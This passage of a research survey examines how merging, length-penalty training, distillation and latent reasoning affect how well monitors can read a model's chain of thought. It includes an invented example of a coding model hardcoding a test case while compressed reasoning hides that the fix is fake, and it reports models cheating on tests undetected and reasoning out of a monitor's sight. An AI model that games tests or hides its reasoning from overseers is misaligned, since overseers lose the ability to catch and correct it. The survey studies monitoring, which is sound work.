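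In the merged model, 1,210 of the SAE's 16,384 entries (about 7%) matched a feature in at least one parent. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had appeared during fine-tuning. A feature for assigning a value to a variable appeared in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.85.

Horn and Elliott conclude that merging and fine-tuning dilute features. However, the low match rate can't be attributed to merging alone, because separately trained SAEs can learn different features even from the same model, and these SAEs were also trained on different data. The merged model was 20% less accurate than each parent on that parent's own kind of text, so the merge did not preserve behaviour. Applying each parent's frozen SAE to the merged model would be a more direct test.

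### Merging and the faithfulness of explanations

Merging can also change how strongly a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to do well on one of four tests of faithfulness, then merged pairs of them with task arithmetic. Each test alters the chain of thought and measures the change in the probability of the original answer:

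- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning short.
- **Adding a mistake** inserts an error and regenerates the rest.
- **Filler** replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the first part and regenerates the rest.

A faithful model should become less confident in its answer after the first three changes, but paraphrasing should not affect its confidence. The table shows the pair with the largest gains, on multiple-choice science questions.

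| Model | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Tuned for early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Tuned for filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Merge of the two tuned models | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The merged model scored far above both parents on three tests but worse than the original on paraphrasing. All six merged pairs followed this pattern. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two objectives reinforce each other. Adding two similar task vectors may instead move the model further in a direction both parents had already moved. Scaling up one parent's task vector by a similar amount would test this.

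The merged models might also have become more sensitive to any change in their reasoning, which would raise the first three scores and worsen the fourth. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the paraphrasing scores moved much less than the others.

All the parent models in this experiment were trained for faithfulness, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer merges, say, a coding model with a chat model. The tests measure faithfulness, not monitorability.

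## Training models to write shorter reasoning

Developers often shorten a model's chain of thought. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Each token takes computation and delays the answer, and the extra length does not reliably improve accuracy. To shorten the reasoning, a developer can train the model with a penalty on length or train a student model on shortened reasoning. Unlike a frozen probe, a monitor that reads text can run on any version of the model, but even a retrained monitor can't read a step that the model no longer writes down.

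### A length penalty for problems the model already solves

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, describe a penalty designed to spare reasoning that the model still needs. The model answers each problem eight times, and a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every incorrect one 0. The penalty applies only if all eight answers are correct. If m is the median length of the eight responses and M the longest, a response of length ℓ then gets

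reward = 1 if ℓ ≤ m, and 1 − (ℓ − m)/(M − m) if ℓ > m

If the median response is 400 tokens long and the longest is 800, a 600-token response gets a reward of 0.5 and the longest gets 0. The training algorithm compares each response with the others for the same problem, so without the penalty the model would learn nothing from eight correct answers, which would all get 1. With the penalty, any difference in their rewards comes from length.

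If the penalty also applied to unsolved problems, the model could gain reward by giving short, wrong answers. Li and colleagues count tokens across the whole response, so the model can't avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer. They also tried cutting responses off at a target length, but this made training unstable, and the responses became longer on average, with meaningless repetition.

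The penalty shortened the responses of MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, by 18.8% with a loss of 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on competition mathematics, and by 37.5% with a loss of 2.7 points. In a related run, further training for accuracy alone more than recovered the lost accuracy, but responses grew back to 97% of their original length.

The training used only mathematics problems, but responses also became 32% shorter on programming tasks and 33% shorter on general knowledge. Training that includes no code could therefore reduce the information available to a monitor for a coding model.

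### What the penalty can remove

The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and how long the response is, but not on what the reasoning contains. Training therefore tends to keep sentences the model needs to answer correctly and remove those that only help a reader.

Suppose a coding model has to make a failing test pass, and any program that passes counts as correct.

- Before compression (invented): "The test expects shipping_cost(3) to be 12, but the function returns 10 because its price table is out of date. I don't have the new table. I could return 12 whenever the weight is 3. That passes the test, but every other weight will still be wrong."
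- After compression (invented): "shipping_cost(3) should be 12. Add that case."

The model writes the same code both times. A monitor that reads the first trace can see that the model knows its fix is fake, but the second looks like an ordinary repair. (A monitor that also reads the code might still notice.)

If the model could find this trick only by writing out the longer version, removing the text would lower its reward. The penalty is therefore most likely to remove text the model doesn't need. It applies to problems the model solves every time, where it probably needs the least written reasoning, but the model then starts writing less on other problems too.

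### How much monitorability GPT-OSS-120B lost

Anwar and colleagues used this penalty to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions. They tested the model on GPQA-Diamond (198 questions of the same kind), AIME (60 competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects).

For each question, they sampled four chains of thought. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each one from 0 to 4 on two scales. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final output, and legibility is whether a person can follow it. The monitorability score is their geometric mean:

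monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

A trace with a coverage of 1 and a legibility of 4 scores 2, while an ordinary average would give it 2.5. If either rating is 0, the score is 0, which makes sense because a monitor needs both coverage and legibility. The table shows the results before and after the 200 steps. "Worst of four" uses only the lowest-scoring trace for each question.

| Benchmark | Median reasoning tokens | Coverage | Monitorability | Worst of four | Accuracy |
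|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 881 → 261 | 3.670 → 3.235 | 3.794 → 3.480 | 3.639 → 3.141 | 50.4% → 44.3% |
| AIME | 2,646 → 1,255 | 3.783 → 3.413 | 3.869 → 3.628 | 3.766 → 3.377 | 77.9% → 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 258 → 89 | 3.927 → 3.793 | 3.958 → 3.872 | 3.907 → 3.747 | 78.6% → 75.5% |

Monitorability fell by 8% on GPQA-Diamond, 6% on AIME and 2% on MMLU-Pro. These losses are small for a model that writes a half to a third as much as before, or less. However, the original scores were close to the maximum of 4, and the gap to the maximum became 2.5 to 3 times as large on all three benchmarks. Most of the loss came from coverage, so missing steps lowered the scores more than hard-to-read text did.

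The average fall of 8% on GPQA-Diamond could mean that every trace became slightly less complete, or that one trace in twelve became useless. The second would be worse for a monitor that has to catch rare misbehaviour. The worst-of-four scores fell by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the average, so the weaker traces lost more.

The direction of the result agrees with *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But the compression experiment used exam questions and did not test whether a monitor could still catch misbehaviour. Coverage measures only whether a reader could reach the same answer from the text. The compressed trace in the shipping example explains the code well enough to get a good coverage score, but it omits what a monitor would most need to know.

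#### Can a language model judge this?

Anwar and colleagues checked the judge by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate some of the same GPQA-Diamond traces. All three judges scored the compressed model 0.18 to 0.19 lower than a version repaired by the method described below. The check did not include the original model, so it is more direct evidence of how much the repair raised scores than of how much compression lowered them.

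Agreement between judges also doesn't show that people would agree with them. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, different language models' ratings of explanations from quantized models generally agreed with one another but had little relation to human ratings. Those ratings were of trustworthiness and coherence, which are more subjective than coverage, but the GPT-OSS-120B experiment had no human raters to compare its judges with.

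The researchers also used a second measure that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. They cut each chain of thought off at successive points, let the model continue, and looked for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 0.10. The share of GPQA-Diamond traces with at least one such passage fell from 41.9% to 37.4% after compression, but the uncertainty is about 7 points either way, so this is only weak support.

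#### The model also became less accurate

The compressed model's score on AIME fell by 19 points, which is too much to call slight, as Anwar and colleagues describe the effect of compression on performance. On that benchmark, the model fails even the weakest standard of behaving the same, a similar average score. Li and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy begins a sustained decline. Their model lost far less accuracy, but they also shortened its responses less.

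The penalty also removed steps that the model needed, which makes it harder to say why monitorability fell. On an AIME problem about counting solutions in an interval that excludes its endpoints, the compressed model counted both endpoints and answered 150, while the repaired version corrected the mistake and correctly answered 149. MMLU-Pro comes closest to a test of compression that preserves behaviour, and it shows the smallest loss of monitorability. Comparing only questions that the model answered the same way before and after compression would give a clearer result.

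Training a model to write shorter reasoning may also make it easier for the model to control what its reasoning shows. When told to restrict its reasoning in various ways, GPT-OSS-120B complied 3.2% of the time before this training and 9.1% afterwards. A model has fewer chances to break a rule in a shorter text, but the rate after training was still 6.1% with an approximate correction for length.

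### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

To restore monitorability, Anwar and colleagues trained the compressed model further, with a reward for reasoning that makes its output more predictable. For a prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output oᵢ. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the model's probability and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The formula compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the reasoning sampled for that prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other samples of reasoning, the average is 0.35 and the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 in all four cases, the reward is zero, because the reasoning does not help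 to predict which output follows.

On average, this reward estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, given the prompt. The researchers cap the highest rewards so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. Anwar and colleagues stress that the method needs no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular monitor.

High predictability alone would allow the private code described earlier, in which "fix the bug" comes to mean cheating. A second term therefore penalizes changes in π(o | x, z), the chance of each output after a given piece of reasoning, from its value at the start of the repair. The model can still change the reasoning it writes. Without this term, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 27.4%, against 46.6% when it was included, and the reasoning became almost four times as long.

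With the looser of two limits, the repair had these effects on the 200-step model:

| Benchmark | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

After the repair, accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks but stayed below the original model's. The repair worked best on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps because it used only science questions like those in that benchmark. On AIME the score rose by 0.057, not much more than the compressed model's standard error of 0.040.

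These percentages look less impressive beside the model that Anwar and colleagues saved halfway through compression:

| Benchmark | 100 steps, no repair: tokens | 100 steps, no repair: monitorability | 200 steps, then repair: tokens | 200 steps, then repair: monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 367 | 3.617 | 384 | 3.657 |
| AIME | 1,583 | 3.734 | 1,637 | 3.685 |
| MMLU-Pro | 115 | 3.910 | 119 | 3.908 |

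A developer could have got much the same result as the repair by stopping compression at step 100. The repair's clearest advantage was on the worst GPQA-Diamond traces, which scored 3.444 with the repair and 3.335 at step 100. Rewarding longer reasoning alongside correct answers recovered more of the average score than the repair did, but produced more text. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 3.702 with an average of 754 tokens, compared with 3.657 and 515 tokens for the repair. Much of the benefit for compressed reasoning may therefore come from writing more.

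The repair has a clearer advantage when a model has learned to hide something. In another experiment, a small Qwen model had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning. A monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% after it. Rewarding length produced reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9%. The repair also changed the model's behaviour, reducing the share of its programs that cheated from 86.3% to 26.6%.

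### Students trained on shortened reasoning

A developer can also shorten a teacher model's reasoning and train a student model on the result. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama and Qwen students in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*. They shortened the reasoning by deleting words or whole steps, or by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite it.

When the teacher's original reasoning was short, the students' reasoning shrank by about as much as the training text had. When the original was long, the students still wrote more than the shortened examples would suggest, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to verbosity that persists through the training. However, the long and short traces came from different sets of questions, so length may not be the only cause.

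A student model that stays verbose may be no easier to monitor than one that writes less. Lyu and colleagues found that long traces repeat and rephrase the same core steps, so some of the extra text may give a monitor no new information.

In mathematics, the students' accuracy fell as the rewriting departed further from the teacher's original steps, but on general questions, replacing the whole structure of the reasoning often worked at least as well as light editing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that such questions allow many valid lines of reasoning. Accuracy is therefore a poor check on monitorability, because a student can still answer well after learning from reasoning that its teacher never used. The study measured only accuracy and length, so it can't show whether a monitor would do worse on these students.

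### Quantized and pruned reasoning models

No published study seems to measure how quantizing or pruning a reasoning model affects the monitorability or faithfulness of its chain of thought. The nearest evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, which prompted six chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to think step by step. These models had no special training in reasoning.

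One of its tests is close to what a monitor does. The prompt contained a planted bias towards a particular answer, and an explanation counted as unfaithful if it did not reflect that bias. Quantization lowered the share of faithful explanations by an average of 3.4%, but some models changed much more. On questions about health claims, one 4-bit method lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 84% to 64%.

These measurements are uncertain. The faithfulness score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a test of logical inference fell even further with 4-bit GPTQ, from 90% to 42%, while another 4-bit method left it at 91%. But the GPTQ version's score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on a second measure of faithfulness, which checks whether the same parts of the input influence the answer and the explanation. An auditor would therefore conclude that GPTQ made the model less faithful or more faithful, depending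 on the measure.

A direct test would run the original and compressed versions of a reasoning model on tasks where both sometimes cheat, and compare how often the same monitor catches each version cheating. The test should also measure how often each version cheats, since the monitor could catch a smaller share of the compressed model's cheating just because that model cheats in different ways.

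## Replacing written reasoning with hidden states

A model that uses latent reasoning keeps its intermediate steps in hidden vectors and writes only the answer. This leaves a monitor no written reasoning to read, whereas a model trained with a length penalty still writes some.

### How the text disappears

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the idea with a form of distillation that compares internal vectors, where the ordinary distillation loss compares outputs:

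1. While the teacher writes out its reasoning, record one vector from each layer, starting with the first layer at the first reasoning token and moving up a layer every few tokens.
2. Train a student to answer from the question and these vectors, without the text.
3. Train a third model, the emulator, to predict the vectors from the question alone.
4. Connect the emulator to the student and train them together on the final answers.

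A teacher adding 30 books to 25 might write "30 + 25" or "25 + 30", and the average of the two resulting vectors matches neither. The emulator therefore picks a word first and then predicts the vector that goes with it, and an observer can read these words. Before step 4, the words resembled the teacher's reasoning, and the system solved 9.4% of validation problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. After step 4, it solved 21.9%, but the words no longer made sense. When the researchers froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached 13.0%, so much of the gain depended on letting the hidden reasoning diverge from the teacher's.

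A simpler method gradually deletes the written reasoning during training. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024), a model first learns to compute 12 × 34 by writing the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. It writes digits in reverse order, so its reasoning is "8 4 + 0 6 3". Training then removes the first token, so the model must start from "4 + 0 6 3", and keeps removing tokens until the model goes straight from the question to the answer. At each stage, the loss covers only the remaining tokens and the answer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that for one problem, deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones, gradual deletion can need as few training examples as written reasoning does.

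*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that replaces written reasoning steps with vectors. A language model normally turns its final-layer vector into a token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the final-layer vector as the next input. During training, one or two of these vectors replace the first written step, then the second, and so on. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text that follows, not whether the vectors encode the steps they replaced.

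CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, does the replacement in a single stage. The same model plays teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write out solutions. As the student, it generates six vectors and then the answer. A third loss term pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", in all M layers:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ (1/M) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

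This loss only trains the six vectors to leave the model in roughly the state it would have reached by reading the written solution, without specifying what they must contain. *LoRi* (2026), a later method, also aligns the student's hidden reasoning with the main directions of the teacher's vectors over the whole solution.

### How much accuracy survives

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

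| Method | Model | Direct answer | Hidden reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled hidden states | GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 22 | 44 |
| Gradual deletion | GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| Gradual deletion | Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Gradual deletion | Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 16.5 | 34.1 | 42.9 |
| CODI | GPT-2 Small | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| CODI | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |

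Only CODI on GPT-2 Small achieves an average score similar to that of written reasoning, which is the weakest standard of sameness. The other models lose 6 to 43 percentage points, so comparisons of their hidden reasoning with written reasoning usually also compare a weaker model with a stronger one. Results are better on narrower tasks. After gradual deletion, GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with 100% with written steps and 0% for a model trained to answer directly.

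The written reasoning in these experiments is also very short. For Coconut and CODI it is mostly bare equations, about 25 tokens per problem in Coconut's case. These results don't show whether six vectors could replace the thousands of tokens a reasoning model writes on a hard problem.

### What a vector can hold

The usual worry about latent reasoning is that a vector can hold far more than a word. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, express this as two upper limits. A token from a vocabulary of size V carries at most log₂V bits. If a hidden vector has d coordinates, and each stores B bits reliably, then

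information in N tokens ≤ N log₂V

information in T vectors ≤ T × d × B

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most 15.6 bits and a 25-token solution carries at most 390 bits. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each hidden state is a vector with 768 coordinates. Even if each coordinate reliably carried only one bit, six of these vectors could carry 4,608 bits, about twelve times as much as the 25-token solution.

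The limit for text applies to what a monitor can recover by reading it. An ordinary model already passes more information than this from one token to the next, because attention also uses the vectors computed at earlier tokens.

A vector with room for thousands of bits may hold only the number 30. If it stores that number along the direction that the model's output matrix already uses for the token "30", anyone with the matrix can read it. Text has low capacity but can still be unreadable, as in the private code where "fix the bug" means cheating. Whether an observer can read a vector depends on how the model encodes the content, and training influences that encoding. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which somewhat favors keeping a word-like encoding.

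Chen and colleagues found that hidden reasoning close to the written steps also worked better, at least in GPT-2. Models that learned hidden reasoning from final answers alone did no better on GSM8K than a model that answered directly (18.7%). Gradually replacing written steps with hidden vectors raised accuracy to 31.2%. Adding a decoder that had to reconstruct each written step from its vectors raised it to 39.1%, compared with 43.1% for written reasoning. They then froze the models and trained a separate probe to recover the written steps from the vectors. Models tended to be more accurate when the probe could recover more of the steps.

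The conclusion that the information retained in the hidden steps strictly limits accuracy is stronger than a correlation across a few versions of GPT-2 can support. The probe can only score content that resembles the written solution, so a model that used another good method would appear to have stored nothing. The best model was also trained with a decoder much like the probe. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these models gain accuracy by abandoning readable steps. The 2023 distillation experiment suggests the opposite, since accuracy more than doubled as the readable words disappeared.

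### Reading the hidden steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether Coconut and CODI models use their hidden vectors at all. They trained models based on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B to generate six vectors per problem, then cut the hidden reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers rarely changed even when the model skipped all six vectors. On GSM8K, the models needed at least some of them.

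Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on logic puzzles probably came from its training and not from a search through vectors. Coconut solved 97.0% of the ProsQA puzzles, which require finding a path through statements such as "every bompus is a wumpus", while written reasoning solved 77.5%. Hao and colleagues suggested that each vector can hold several branches of a search at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer directly, in writing or through vectors. On the logic puzzles, direct answers were as accurate as hidden reasoning to within 0.4 percentage points. On GSM8K, hidden reasoning ranged from 2.4 points worse than direct answers to 5.9 points better. An auditor who finds nothing in the vectors may therefore be looking at vectors that the model barely uses.

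For GSM8K, Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each vector and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. One problem asks for the total time someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, and the top-ranked tokens at three successive points included 30, 40 and 70. A program searched for such solutions by working backwards from the answer, and found a complete reference solution for 65–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones, depending on the model. It found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2–8% of the time.

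The program could take a step's inputs from the question. When it wasn't allowed to, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models. The vectors in those models mostly hold intermediate results, and the program supplies the rest of the equation.

#### Finding a solution without knowing it in advance

A monitor usually has no reference solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second search that doesn't need one. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each vector and lists the sums, products and other operations that could have produced it. To test a candidate such as 10 × 3 = 30, the search changes a number in the question, say 10 to 12, and checks whether the vector now gives 36. It then links the steps that pass into a complete solution.

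The search worked best on the GPT-2 version of Coconut. It found a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Results for correct answers varied a lot between models, with the Llama version of Coconut scoring up to 49 percentage points below the GPT-2 version. Overall, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report verified solutions for a majority of correct answers in their abstract, but for "nearly a majority" in the body of the paper. Only a minority of wrong answers had a verified solution.

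They suggest that a model skips steps when it goes wrong and is then more likely to miscalculate. The searches themselves probably explain part of the gap:

- The first search looks for the correct solution, and it can succeed only if the correct answer is among the ten top-ranked tokens at the end. That is always true of correct answers but true of only 46.5–56.0% of wrong ones.
- The second search considers only valid arithmetic. If a model computes 5 × 8 as 45, the program can't list that step, however clearly the vector shows 45.
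- The second search also needs the model to get the altered problem right, which is less likely for a problem it has just got wrong.

A low rate for wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning behind them is unreadable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that finding a solution doesn't prove that the model used it either. However, they cite an earlier study that swapped activations in CODI and found that the model's stored intermediate results affected its answers.

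#### What the gap means for catching failures

These searches explain a model's reasoning best when the answer is right, but a monitor mainly needs explanations of failures. A missing solution could still serve as a warning. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the search finds a solution for 70% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Flagging every answer without a solution would catch 80 of the 100 wrong answers, but it would also flag 270 correct ones, and it would not show why any of the wrong answers were wrong.

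A monitor that detects errors may also miss misbehaviour, because a model can cheat or deceive while getting every intermediate step right. Researchers therefore need to test for the misbehaviour itself.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) ran such a test on four versions of Llama 3.2 1B in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* One version writes its reasoning, one answers directly, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, use hidden vectors. CODI has weak supervision because its loss doesn't specify what each vector should hold. SIM-CoT has strong supervision because an added decoder must reconstruct each written step from the matching vector.

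The models answered GSM8K problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from the ECQA dataset. The researchers planted a hint in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed its answer to the hinted one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint, so it had to infer what the model would have answered without it. The hint was always correct. If it had been wrong, a monitor could usually have detected reliance by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

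Some of the models did not naturally follow hints. The hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four models to use hints and saved copies that relied on them to different degrees.

The table compares two kinds of monitor by AUC, averaged over these copies. The text monitor is a fine-tuned language model that reads the question, the answer and any written reasoning. For the two latent models, it also reads the top ten tokens that the logit lens gives for each vector. The probe reads the activations at the answer. The second figure in each pair is for a new dataset of the same kind, and the first is calculated from the second and the reported change.

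| Model | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Everyday questions, text monitor | Everyday questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |
| Direct answer | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

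Latent reasoning was sometimes as easy to monitor as written reasoning, or easier. The probe worked about equally well on all four models for familiar mathematics. For familiar everyday questions, it worked clearly better on CODI than on the model that writes its reasoning. The type of task and the monitor's access to activations mattered more than whether the reasoning was visible.

In mathematics, written reasoning helps reveal when a model relied on a hint, because the reasoning then often contradicts the answer. In one case, the model's steps led to 80, which was wrong, but it then wrote "The answer is: 60", the correct answer given in the hint. Such mismatches appeared in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On everyday questions, the figures were 26% and 7%, since the model can write a plausible argument for almost any option. When Ferreira and colleagues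 forced a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from another question, the text monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Strong supervision did not help with monitoring. On mathematics, the text monitor scored about 0.83 reading the output of SIM-CoT's decoder and 0.89 reading the logit lens tokens. On everyday questions, the decoder produced little except phrases beginning with "People". Both latent models also became much harder to monitor on new everyday questions, where the probe on SIM-CoT was barely better than chance.

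The experiment provides only limited evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. The hint is always correct, so a model that relies on it would otherwise have got the question wrong. A monitor can therefore do well by recognising questions that are too hard for the model. This would explain why the text monitor scores 0.87 on the model that answers directly, whose output contains no reasoning. Deception may not be detectable from the difficulty of the question.

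The monitors in the table were also trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they had to detect. Only the written reasoning worked with a monitor that had no such training. That monitor, an ordinary language model with a prompt, scored about 0.88 on familiar mathematics. An auditor who doesn't know in advance what to look for can still read the written reasoning, but would not know which probe to fit to hidden states.

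### Ordinary models that reason without writing

Models can also do more without written reasoning even when nobody has trained them to hide it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 models to answer immediately, with reasoning modes turned off, then repeated the test with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before each answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the problem, but it gives the model more tokens to compute with. The table shows some of the models' percentage accuracy on chains of five to seven arithmetic operations and on four-digit multiplication.

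| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The filler raised some models' scores by 10 points or more and had no effect on others. The results for Opus 4.6, which gained the most, and the two GPT models are less certain because their providers don't let users insert filler into an answer, so the models had to write it themselves. The extra computation doesn't fully explain the gains, because in one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, a different filler still helped after the researchers had blocked it from drawing on the question.

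The columns without filler matter more for monitoring. GPT-5.2 solved about a quarter of the arithmetic problems without writing any steps, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them. Opus improved from one version to the next on arithmetic but not on multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues caution against ranking models by these figures because they could not control how each provider runs its models and because the tasks are artificial.

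This is a change in capability between models, not a transformation of one model. Nobody made GPT-5.5 by removing GPT-5.2's written reasoning, so there is no original whose text an auditor could compare with the new model's hidden steps. The effect on a text monitor is still similar, because a model that can solve a problem internally has less need to write down the steps that the monitor would read. Activations may still reveal some of these steps. In Qwen3-235B, linear probes on the filler tokens could partly predict the answer to a counting task before the model wrote it.

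## Formal verification of quantized networks

Almost every measurement so far covers only a sample of inputs. A verifier must determine whether any input in a chosen region makes the network produce a forbidden output. In the earlier example, where each pixel of an image may change by at most ε, the forbidden outputs are those that rank a wrong label first. An input that produces a forbidden output is called a counterexample.

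Whether a network meets a requirement can depend on its numerical precision, so a verifier for a quantized network has to model the rounding. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) cite a network from earlier work that meets a requirement at some precisions and violates it at others.

### Activation patterns

Verification is best developed for networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is a linear function of its input. Linear inequalities also describe the inputs that produce this activation pattern. Finding the largest output for one pattern is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

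A small example network has one input x between 0 and 3, two neurons n₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and n₂ = ReLU(2 − x), and output n₁ + n₂. The verification problem is to determine whether the output can exceed 2.

| Active neurons | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 to 2 | (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1 | 1 |
| n₁ only | 2 to 3 | x − 1 | 2 |
| n₂ only | 0 to 1 | 2 − x | 2 |
| Neither | None | – | – |

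The four rows prove that it can't. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Each network in ACAS Xu, a standard set of test networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 neurons, which allows about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

Verifiers try to avoid listing every combination of cases. They first calculate a range for each neuron's input, since a neuron whose input is always positive needs no second case. For each remaining neuron, they use a linear relaxation, which replaces the bent ReLU curve with the area between two straight lines. If the resulting bound on the output is too loose, they split a neuron into one case per linear piece and recompute the bound, a method called branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the search tree grows exponentially, so verifiers try to discard cases early. *The 7th International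 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

### Why the general problem is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here, "yes" means that a bad input exists. An activation pattern can serve as the certificate, because checking it takes one linear program. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves every instance of them in less than exponential time.

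Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, recall the proof that verifying ReLU networks is this hard. It turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, each variable is 0 or 1, and every clause, such as "a or b or not c", has to be true. Small groups of ReLUs can do the logic:

- **Not c** is ReLU(1 − c).
- **A clause** adds its three terms to get s and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 0 if all the terms are 0 and 1 otherwise.
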